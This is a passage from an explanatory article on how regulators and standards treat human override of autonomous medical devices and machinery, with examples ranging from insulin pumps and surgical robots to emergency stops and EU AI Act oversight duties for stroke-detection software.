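# Human override in the regulation of autonomous medical devices and robots, and its application to AI agents

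## What human override means and how these devices are regulated

Human override is a person's ability to stop, correct, replace or reverse what an automated system is doing or has decided. Examples include the emergency stop button on a factory robot and a patient's freedom to change the dose a pump has calculated. Engineers and regulators have written rules on override for decades, because machines that need little human input have long delivered drugs, cut bone and moved heavy loads. The rules differ on which abilities a person must keep once the machine is running. Developers now face much the same choice with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps by using tools to take actions such as placing an order or sending a message.

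### Five powers over one insulin pump

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and many wear a small pump that delivers it under the skin. On the t:slim X2, a pump from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, software called Control-IQ uses sensor readings to predict glucose levels and adjusts the insulin dose accordingly. According to Tandem's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology*, the current version raises, lowers or suspends the steady background flow, and can add a larger single dose, a "correction bolus", when it predicts glucose above a set threshold.

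This makes the pump part of a closed-loop device, one that measures a bodily variable and automatically adjusts treatment to control that variable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describes the general design in *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) as a sensor, a control algorithm, and an actuator that delivers the drug or energy. Ventilators that adjust oxygen automatically and systems that adjust the dose of a blood-pressure drug are also closed-loop devices.

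What can the wearer of such a pump still do? Five different things, and it is easy to run them together.

The wearer can stop the insulin pump without knowing what the right dose would have been. Tandem Diabetes Care's quick reference sheet *Control-IQ Technology* shows a "Stop Insulin" command in the options menu, and an older Tandem sheet shows the warning that this command stops all insulin deliveries. Stopping the pump prevents a wrong dose, but it leaves the diabetes untreated, which is also dangerous if the wearer does nothing else.

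Taking over, where treatment continues but a person decides the dose, is harder. The Omnipod 5, a rival system from Insulet, has two modes for this purpose. According to its clearance documents (FDA, 2025), the algorithm controls delivery in Automated Mode and is off in Manual Mode. Someone who takes over a drug infusion midway needs to know how much has already been given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and why the automation ended. FDA recommends that closed-loop devices display all of this information.

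At mealtimes the wearer also approves the dose before the pump delivers any of it. In the instruction sheet from Tandem Diabetes Care (2016), the wearer enters a glucose value, the pump calculates a dose, and the wearer checks it and taps "yes".

The same screens let the wearer reject an output by tapping the recommended number and typing a different one. A person can have the power to approve or to reject without having both. For example, someone may be able to veto an output but have no way to enter a better one. A doctor may also disregard a computer's diagnosis without ever having approved anything. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible to disregard an output in this way.

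The wearer mostly cannot reverse a dose, because insulin cannot be taken back once it is under the skin. According to the 2016 sheet, the user can cancel a dose, but only "the undelivered portion" of it. The pump's home screen shows the current "insulin on board", the insulin still working in the body. The sample screen shows 1.1 units, with an hour and nine minutes to go. A wearer who regrets a dose can eat sugar to compensate, but this does not remove the insulin. For this reason, FDA suggests that designers consider a cap on the total amount of drug over time, including drug to which the body has not yet responded.

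A person can hold one of these powers over an action and lack another, even within a single pump. Cambridge University Hospitals explain in a patient leaflet that Control-IQ deals with high glucose in two ways. Sometimes the pump suggests a correction and the user delivers it. When the software predicts glucose above 10 mmol/L and the background flow has already reached its maximum, the pump delivers 60% of the calculated correction in the background without the user's prior approval.

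Manufacturers have since gone further in removing the approval step. According to FDA, users of the iLet Bionic Pancreas enter their body weight at the start and afterwards announce meals only as small, medium or large. PMLive reports that Diabeloop's DBLG2 won clearance in the United States and the EU with meal announcements optional. In trials, people who announced no meals during the day spent on average 3 to 6 percentage points less time in the target glucose range. Overall rates of dangerously low glucose did not change, though they varied considerably between individuals. According to Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*, a third system, CamAPS Liberty, gained European approval in January 2026 for a mode without carbohydrate counting or manual meal doses.

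### How the rules bind

A rule about override may be legally binding or only advisory, and its wording does not always make clear which. The main US statute on medical devices is the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the FDA issues regulations under it that also have the force of law. In the EU, by contrast, a "regulation" is legislation that applies directly in every member state.

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Committees of engineers, manufacturers and regulators write them, mostly within the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). In ISO's risk management standard, *Medical devices* (2019), the word "shall" means only that a manufacturer must do something to claim compliance with the standard. Regulators give some standards extra weight. The FDA "recognises" certain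 standards, and manufacturers can then cite conformity with them in their applications. The EU "harmonises" a standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, after which authorities must presume that a device that follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A manufacturer can still show in another way that its device meets those requirements.

Regulators occasionally turn a standard into law. Since 2 February 2026, the US rule on manufacturers' quality systems has incorporated by reference ISO 13485, the international standard on that subject.

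Guidance has the least legal force. "Should" in an FDA guidance document means that the agency recommends something but does not require it. For example, FDA's 2023 guidance recommends that when a closed-loop device is in a fallback mode (a state the device enters by itself on detecting a fault), nothing should impede the user's ability to take over delivery safely. A manufacturer may take a different approach if it satisfies the statute and the regulations.

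*Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), FDA's binding rule for insulin-dosing software, is mostly about proven performance and safe behaviour under failure. The manufacturer must supply clinical data on performance and a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely. It must also document measures that keep therapy safe when the connection between sensor, software and pump drops out. The device must store a record of commands, alarms and malfunctions. The rule does not require a stop control or a manual mode. The wearer's stop command is on the pump, which has its own regulation.

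### Routes to the market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and labelling rules. Class II devices must also meet "special controls" for their type, such as those just described. Class III devices normally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

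Most class II devices that need FDA review take a shorter path, the 510(k), named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. Any device of a type that was not on the market before 28 May 1976 starts in class III automatically, however small its risk. If the device has low to moderate risk and no predicate, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to place it in a lower class through De Novo classification, as Tandem did for Control-IQ. The FDA had approved earlier insulin-dosing software in class III, each program as part of one fixed system, according to Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019). Tandem filed its De Novo request in July 2019, and that December the FDA placed the software in class II, which allowed it to serve as a predicate.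 Tandem's successor to the software, Control-IQ+, received 510(k) clearance under the same regulation in May 2025, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), and the Omnipod 5 algorithm did in December.

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, warn of "predicate creep", in which repeated changes from one 510(k) clearance to the next can produce a much more complex device. In principle, a machine could take over human functions a little with each clearance, without regulators reassessing the device as a whole.

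The EU has no central agency that approves devices. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, replaced two older directives, one of them only for active implants. It sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. For most class I devices, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. For higher classes, it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state designates to audit manufacturers and review their technical files. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it throughout the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify these rules and amend the AI Act's list of related product laws.

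### Where an override falls in risk management

Both systems expect manufacturers to manage risk in a structured way, usually by following ISO 14971. The manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm could be, reduces the risk, and monitors the product after it goes on sale. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, so manufacturers establish their own criteria.

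ISO 14971 does rank the ways to reduce risk, and *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains the order. A manufacturer first tries to make the design inherently safe, so that the hazardous situation cannot arise, for example by putting live electrical parts out of reach. Where that is impossible, it adds protective measures such as covers, barriers and alarms. Warnings, instructions and training come last, for whatever risk remains. The European Union wrote the same "order of priority" into Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, so the ranking is a legal requirement there.

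Neither text explicitly classifies override. A stop button looks most like a protective measure, since it is part of the device and cuts off a hazard already in progress, and alarms, which are the most similar feature, are explicitly in that group. But unlike a cover over a live wire, a stop button works only if somebody notices the problem, understands it and presses in time, which depends on training and instructions. Override therefore seems to belong somewhere between protective measures and information for users, and in either case below safe design. As an example of safe design, the controller of a closed-loop machine for oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air, which is one of the constraints that FDA suggests. A manufacturer that could build in such a limit would struggle to justify relying on a vigilant nurse to catch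 the error instead.

Manufacturers must check whether a risk control adds new risk, as a stop command can on a device that keeps someone alive. They must also verify that the control works. An engineer can test a cover at a bench, but for a fallback mode that needs a human response, FDA recommends verifying that users can respond and carry out the tasks the design assigns to them.

### Grading autonomy

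How much override a device needs depends partly on how much it does on its own, but people use the terms for this loosely. A joint group of IEC and ISO experts tried to clarify them in technical report TR 60601-4-1, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). The report defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The experts advise using "autonomous" with care because it strictly means having full autonomy, and they discourage using "automatic" to describe a degree of autonomy.

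The report grades a device by four functions listed in Nagy and Haidegger (2022), *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*: generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. For the insulin pump, generating means working out possible doses, selecting means choosing one, executing means delivering it, and monitoring means checking glucose and the pump itself. A person, the device, or both together can perform each function.

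The report provides information and sets no requirements. Its drafters thought the field too new for a general standard, and IEC lists the text as unchanged until 2028. They also cautioned manufacturers against treating autonomy as a safety feature in itself. Airlines often introduced automation to control risk, but in numerous cases investigators found that it had contributed heavily to a fatal accident.

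Surgeons and robotics researchers mostly use a simpler scale from 0 to 5, based on the levels for self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues define each level by who performs each of the four functions.

| Level | Who generates and selects the plan | Who executes and monitors |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon, with no robot |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, with help from the robot such as tremor filtering |
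| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon, who supplies the parameters and selects a preprogrammed task | Robot, for that task |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot generates options for the patient; surgeon selects or revises | Robot |
| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot generates and selects; surgeon approves | Robot, which must be able to finish without help |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot, with no prior approval | Robot, in all conditions |

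Most FDA-cleared robots are at level 1. Under this definition, the surgeon may supervise and can intervene safely even at level 5. The scale therefore grades how much the robot depends on the surgeon, but does not specify what control the surgeon has over the robot.

A single autonomy level omits how a surgeon and a robot divide the work. Think Surgical's TSolution One robot mills bone for hip and knee replacements. Its software designs a plan around the patient's anatomy, and the robot then cuts the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on automation in the operating room, describes active bone-milling robots in much the same way, including the surgeon's validation of the plan, but calls the milling a level-4 action. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but seem to differ on whether to give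 more weight to the choice of plan, which stays with the surgeon, or to the cutting, which the robot does.

Describing each function separately is more informative than a rating of 3 or 4. The software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and both monitor. The surgeon can therefore approve or reject the plan, but cannot reverse the cut, because milled bone does not grow back into place. Neither rating shows whether the surgeon could finish the cut by hand if the robot stopped halfway.

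Dental robots at the same level of autonomy can also differ in what they require of the surgeon. According to *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, some level-2 systems need the surgeon to position the arm in the patient's mouth, while others reach the site by themselves. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting autonomy along several dimensions, including who approves high-risk actions and who can override. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of surgical robotics and training, goes further and calls for every automated function to have a declared handover plan, override rights and a specified type of supervisor who is accountable for it.

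### Four positions on what a person must keep

Regulators, standards committees and manufacturers take four broad approaches to human override. Much of the law on machinery requires a stop control on every machine so that a person can always end hazardous motion. In surgery, the prevailing view is that a clinician should direct the device throughout or approve each action in advance. Designers of closed-loop devices rely more on the machine to reach and keep a safe state by itself, since the person may be absent, asleep or too slow. The most permissive approach allows a device to act alone once its manufacturer has shown that it performs well enough.

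## The case for a stop control on every machine

A robot arm can follow its program exactly while its gripper drags a worker's sleeve towards a set of rollers. The program has no information about the sleeve, but a colleague two metres away can see it. Machinery engineers conclude that the colleague needs a way to stop the arm regardless of what the controller has computed, and without any knowledge of robotics. They expect controllers to fail occasionally, sometimes in ways nobody anticipated.

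A stop control is appealing partly because it demands little. It is far easier for a manufacturer to show that one simple stop function works than to show that the control software is right in every situation, and a worker can use the control without diagnosing the fault. The worker can only stop the machine, however, and cannot correct a robot's bad weld or finish the job with this control. In a factory that is usually enough, because a robot arm that stands still is mostly no longer dangerous. The case is weaker where standing still is also dangerous.

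The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, turns this view into law. It applies from January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive and covers most powered equipment with a moving part. It requires every machine to have a control that brings the machine safely to a complete stop and takes priority over the start controls. Most machines must also have at least one emergency stop, a manual control for averting present or imminent danger.

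The European Union's machinery regulation requires an emergency stop on machines, except those on which it would not lessen the risk and tools that a person holds or guides by hand. A portable tool must instead pose no risk of continuing to run after the operator releases the handles, so the operator can stop it by letting go. The regulation does not cover military machinery, machinery for temporary use in research laboratories or most household appliances.

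### What the emergency stop must do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), sets out the engineering requirements. A single human action, such as pushing a button or pulling a rope, must trigger the stop. The function must be available at all times and override all others in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as the release of a trapped person. The machine then stays stopped until someone deliberately resets the device. The reset must not start the machine, because the person doing it may not know that a colleague is still behind the guard.

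Another clause in the ISO standard requires designers to build the function so that a person can decide to press the button without considering what will happen next. A worker who stops to wonder whether the button will ruin a batch or drop a load loses the time it was supposed to save, so the designer has to think through the consequences beforehand. This is feasible on a milling machine but much harder on a device that delivers a treatment the patient depends on.

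A person caught in a robot cell may be in danger from the conveyor as well as the robot, so European Union law requires stop controls to stop all related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. If a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others except for their stop controls, so that anyone at any position can still halt the machine.

Neither text allows a manufacturer to omit a guard because the machine has an emergency stop. ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" that must not replace safeguards, and the Machinery Regulation calls it a backup. The ranking of risk controls in ISO 14971 supports the same conclusion.

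### Stopping with and without power

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which specify how a machine should come to rest after someone presses the stop button. Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms, summarises them in *Stop Categories*.

| Stop category | How the machine stops | Drive power once it is still |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Immediate removal of power | Off |
| 1 | Controlled stop under power | Off |
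| 2 | Controlled stop under power | On |

The choice of stop category depends on the risk assessment and on what the machine has to do, according to Schneider Electric, a supplier of industrial controls. Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains that in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, while in a category 1 stop the arm stays on the path and loses power only at standstill. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or when a fault appears in the safety-related part of the control system. Category 0 makes sense after such a fault because an orderly stop needs a working controller, and the controller may no longer be reliable. On controllers from ABB, another robot maker, the emergency stop can be category 0 or category 1 but not category 2, which leaves the drives live, according to ABB's *Safety manual for robot*.

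The main objection to a universal stop control is that cutting power can itself hurt someone. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, warns that a robot's arm can drop on a worker when a hydraulic line leaks and loses pressure. An electromagnetic chuck, which grips the workpiece in a machine tool, releases it if the current fails. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic chucks as equipment that may have to keep running through an emergency stop.

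Legged robots make the objection hardest to answer. A humanoid stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so if someone cuts the power it falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Novanta, a component maker, sits on the ISO working group for these machines, and its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* presents their tendency to lose stability as the new problem for safety design. According to the ISO proposal for a standard, such robots were already in use but no existing standard covered them. The standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

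Work on the missing standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025. The standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". This wording supports the objection, since a stop that cuts power could make such a machine unstable. By mid-2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on requirements that can still change. According to the public abstract, the standard will cover all significant hazards of these robots in industrial use, but the abstract gives no rule for how one must stop.

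Until the committee settles such a rule, manufacturers have to work from the general ones, which have always distinguished stopping a machine from cutting its power. ISO 13850 requires the machine to stop its hazardous movements without creating additional hazards, if necessary through a predetermined shutdown sequence. The European Union allows an emergency stop to trigger "safeguard movements" where needed, and requires designers to ensure that no moving part falls. A humanoid that crouches under power and then switches off, as in a category 1 stop, could satisfy both texts, while one that collapses onto a bystander when someone presses the button would be hard to reconcile with either.

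For a legged machine, however, no stop seems to be both gentle and fully independent of the controller. The argument for the button was that it works whatever the controller does, but a robot can crouch only if its balance software keeps working for another second or two. If it has failed, the person pressing the button is relying on the software she is trying to overrule. An engineer can limit this dependence by fitting a separate timer that cuts the power after a set interval, whether or not the robot has reached the floor. The robot may still fall, but only in the rarer case where the crouch has failed.

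### A stop that nobody has to press

The standards also require a protective stop, which the machine's safeguards trigger automatically, so that stopping in time does not depend on a person. ABB's *Product manual* gives the example of presence-sensing devices, which connect to dedicated safety inputs on the robot's controller. If a worker steps into the sensor's field, the robot halts, even if nobody is watching. Some companies make the pairing an internal rule, such as Microsoft, whose *Robot Safety Basics* requires a protective stop and an independent emergency stop on every robot system.

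ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition took nearly eight years and was the first major revision since 2011, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Part 1 covers the robot by itself, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an incomplete machine because a bare arm has no gripper or task yet. This part includes emergency, protective and normal stops, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*. Part 2 covers the finished application.

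The 2025 edition also specifies how reliable each stop must be. ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a (lowest) to e (highest). A parallel standard, IEC 62061, uses safety integrity levels (SIL). Both stops are mandatory. By default, Part 2 requires performance level c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop and the higher level d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm.

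The automatic stop has to be more dependable than the stop button, probably because people rely on it more often. A worker may walk into a scanner's field dozens of times in a shift, trusting it to stop the machine each time, but needs the button only on the rare occasion when something else has gone wrong.

*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, lists ways to meet the new minimum. One is SIL 2 with a probability of dangerous failure below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which means fewer than about one such failure in 2.3 million hours, or 258 years, of continuous running. Another is a design that tolerates one hardware fault without losing the safety function.

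Sometimes a worker has to be close to a live robot, for instance to teach it a new movement with a hand-held control unit. In these cases Part 2 limits the robot's speed to 250 mm per second, according to IBF Solutions. At that speed, an arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop travels at most 75 mm. Under certain conditions the standard also requires an enabling function, typically a switch that the worker keeps pressed while the robot moves. Letting go triggers a protective stop, so the robot stops even if the worker panics, faints or drops the unit.

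None of this applies directly to an operating theatre, because ISO 10218-1 excludes medical and healthcare robots. It also excludes service robots that the public can reach, which come under ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics* (2024), a draft replacement for the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, covers service robots in homes and on commercial premises but also excludes medical robots. The formal enquiry on the draft closed in November 2024, and in spring 2026 the catalogue still listed the new edition as unpublished. If its stop requirements differ from those of ISO 13850, they will take precedence, because a standard for a particular group of machines overrides a general one.

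### How far away the sensor must be

A protective stop helps only if the machine is still before the person arrives. ISO 13855 turns this into a distance. BSI's *Safety of machinery. Positioning of safeguards* (2024) is the British version of the current edition, which replaced that of 2010, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives its basic formula:

S = (K × T) + D + Z

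S is the minimum distance between the edge of the sensor's field and the danger zone. K is the speed at which a person approaches, 1600 mm per second for walking and 2000 for a reaching hand. T is the total time from detection to standstill, and a manufacturer that measures T uses the slowest of ten measurements. D (D_DS in the standard) allows for how far a person can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor responds. Z covers uncertainties such as measurement error.

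DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guidance paper from Germany's statutory accident insurers, works through a robot with a camera system above it that watches a cylinder of space. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walks 1600 × 0.3 = 480 mm. The cameras can reliably detect anything at least 55 mm thick, which is enough to catch an upper arm but not a forearm. A forearm and outstretched hand could therefore slip through first, and the standard sets that reach at 12 × (55 − 40) + 208 = 388 mm. The insurers then add 50 mm for uncertainty about the person's position and 55 mm for the detection limit:

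S = 480 + 388 + 50 + 55 = 973 mm

A coarser camera that detects only objects of 70 mm or more might miss the whole arm, so the reach rises to 850 mm and the total to 1450 mm. The 15 mm difference in what the sensor can detect adds almost half a metre to the distance. If slower brakes increased the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, the distance would grow by 320 mm.

The formula has no term for a human decision because a person would react too slowly. Even if a colleague noticed the intruder and hit the emergency stop within one second, the intruder would walk 1600 mm in that time, more than the entire distance in either version of the example. An emergency stop cannot replace the sensor, but it can still limit an injury, free someone who is already caught or end a fault that no sensor was set up to detect.

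The calculation assumes that people walk, so someone running would arrive too soon. It also assumes that they leave the safeguard alone. The DGUV researchers simulated assembly work beside a robot in virtual reality and found that some operators kept well clear of the detection zone, while others accepted setting it off if that did not slow them down much. Frequent unwanted stops give workers a reason to tamper with the system. The insurers therefore recommend zones that fit closely around the danger, with markings on the floor and at height.

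For mobile robots, the current edition of ISO 13855 adds another term to the formula because the robot can also move toward the person. Pilz writes this term as S_M and calculates it from the robot's starting speed, possible acceleration and braking.

### Machines that learn or drive themselves

The Machinery Regulation has extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which can change after the machine has left the factory, for instance through machine learning. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether an operator makes them or the machine generates them while learning. For example, a robot may learn a faster way to stack boxes, but only within the limits of its safety functions. Nothing may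 keep the machine from stopping after a stop command.

The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for proof of conformity. If a safety component itself relies on machine learning, as a camera that recognises people might, the manufacturer cannot certify it alone. The European Parliament lists such components among six categories that need third-party assessment.

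The regulation's general section on stopping, including the emergency stop, does not apply to the driving of autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless vehicles on a farm or in a warehouse. Instead, the European Union requires these machines to work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, to detect nearby people, animals and obstacles, or to do both where the risk assessment calls for it. Where relevant, they must also have a supervisory function that sends alerts to a person at a distance and lets that person order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. These orders work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or by camera, and the machine cannot operate if the function is inactive.

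A supervisor is thus required for the machine to run, but the regulation does not make safety depend on how fast she reacts. It defines supervision as "non permanent", and the control system must carry out the safety functions by itself even when the supervisor is giving orders. Under a separate rule on ergonomics, designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. Lawmakers appear to have accepted that a person who watches a machine work normally all day will not be ready when it goes wrong.

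Machinery with high-risk AI was going to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for AI in products take effect. Until standards for the new requirements exist, manufacturers can show conformity by following standards written for the AI Act.

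KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, reports that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, lists the move among the rollbacks of AI safeguards that the network urged lawmakers to reject. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from a French organisation for the prevention of occupational risks, is more cautious. It says that the stated aim is to reorganise the obligations, and that whether protection is maintained depends on what the Commission writes. The requirements the Commission must carry over include those on human oversight, among them the AI Act's provision for stopping a system.

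## Human oversight of medical AI under European law

Medical devices stayed under the AI Act when machinery was removed from it in July 2026. The Act uses "human oversight" to mean people's ability to understand, monitor and intervene in a high-risk AI system. From 2 August 2028, its oversight requirements will apply directly to many devices, unless a second reform now before the European Parliament removes them first. The requirements cover a stop control, what the person in charge knows about the system, and whether the hospital has given her the authority and support to act.

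### Which devices count as high-risk AI

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets a two-part test for AI in regulated products. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party assessment before it goes on sale.

The third party that assesses a medical device is a notified body, so the device's class largely determines whether its AI is high-risk. AI devices in class IIa or above are generally high-risk, while most in class I are not. The Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, so most diagnostic AI is high-risk. Such software is in class III if the resulting decisions could cause death or irreversible harm.

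The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how the two laws fit together. The Artificial Intelligence Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which includes national device authorities, wrote it as a set of questions and answers. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a commentary on the guidance, the AI Act does not change a device's class. Manufacturers may also add the Act's requirements to their existing quality system, technical file and conformity assessment, provided these cover both laws in full. The notified body then reviews human oversight as part of the file it already examines.

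The July 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users or optimises performance is no longer automatically high-risk if its failure cannot endanger anyone, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). This might exempt a function that shortens a scanner's warm-up time. It would not exempt a program that looks for strokes, because the program is itself the device and its errors can harm patients.

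### What Article 14 requires

The provider, usually the device manufacturer, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The second paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters most where these risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. It therefore ranks roughly where override does in ISO 14971, after safe design.

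The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its authority, such as a hospital. A button that dismisses an alert is a built-in measure, while a rule that a radiologist reads every scan is a measure the hospital carries out. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before the product goes on sale, and cannot leave the hospital to work out how to supervise it.

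The fourth paragraph lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output without checking it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
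- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list does not include the power to approve an output before it takes effect. Article 14's fifth paragraph requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for policing and border control. Lawmakers wrote no similar rule for medicine. A device that acts first and lets a clinician interrupt it could therefore comply with Article 14, if that arrangement is proportionate to its risks. The article also does not require that a person be able to finish the device's task by hand.

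### What the hospital must do

A provider can supply a well-designed override but may have no influence over who is on duty to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* addresses this by placing duties on the deployer, such as a hospital. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It remains free to organise its own staff and resources.

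Each of these conditions can fail separately. A junior doctor may see that an alert is wrong but lack the authority to overrule the protocol it triggers. A consultant may have both the skill and the authority but lack support if she covers three hospitals at night and cannot open a scan for an hour.

The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. This could matter when a radiology department buys a new scanner whose images differ from those the software was built for. If the hospital has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

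The Act's separate rule on AI literacy is less strict. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. Since July 2026 they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy and do not have to guarantee any individual's level, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act. The duty to choose competent and trained overseers for high-risk systems still applies.

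These duties largely do not apply to patients who treat themselves at home, because the definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Oversight of devices used at home therefore depends mainly on what the manufacturer builds in. If the software in an insulin pump counts as high-risk AI, a hospital that uses the pump on a ward has to assign a competent overseer, but a patient who wears it at home does not. It is unclear whether the clinic that prescribed the pump would count as its deployer.

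### Article 14 applied to stroke software

Suppose a hospital runs software that checks every head CT scan for a blocked artery, moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's queue, and alerts the stroke team. Speed matters because brain tissue dies while the artery stays blocked. The Act's device rules do not apply yet, so no authority has enforced Article 14 against such a product. The table is therefore an interpretation of the text, not settled law.

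| Ability | Would probably satisfy it | Would probably not |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Detection rates for each type of blockage and scanner, and a list of scans the software could not read | One overall accuracy figure in the manual |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Training on real errors, or a screen that asks for the doctor's own reading first | A single sentence of warning in the instructions |
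| Interpret the output | The suspected artery marked on the image, with the share of alerts that prove correct | A bare score such as 0.83 |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A doctor can dismiss an alert and move the scan back in the queue | A queue that only the software can reorder |
| Intervene or stop | A command that ends the analysis, restores the normal queue and notifies the team | Muting the alerts on one phone |

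An invented example shows why a single accuracy figure is not enough. Out of 1,000 scans, 40 show a blocked artery. The software finds 90% of the blockages and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans, which gives 36 correct alerts and 48 false ones. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but only 43% of its alerts are correct. A doctor told only the overall accuracy would trust the alerts far too much.

The software also misses four patients, and the power to disregard an output is of little use to them because there is no alert to disregard. A doctor will find their blockages only by reading the scans anyway. Those scans may even wait longer than they would without the software, since the 48 false alarms can move ahead of them in the queue. The best protection is probably a measure the hospital carries out, such as having a person read every scan in full within a fixed time. Article 14 allows the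 provider to specify such a measure but does not explicitly require it.

Article 14 covers reversing the system's output, which is not the same as undoing its consequences. A doctor can cancel the alert but cannot take back a clot-dissolving drug that the team has already given, and the same limit applies to insulin.

Stroke-alert software is easier to stop safely than a legged robot, which can fall on someone when it halts. But a stroke team that has relied on alerts for a year may take silence to mean that no patient has a blockage. A halt is therefore safe only if the team knows about it and returns to its earlier routine.

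Automation bias is the hardest of the five to assess. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of it, but the article does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. A radiologist could describe automation bias correctly in training and still follow a wrong alert.

### The standard that would settle the details

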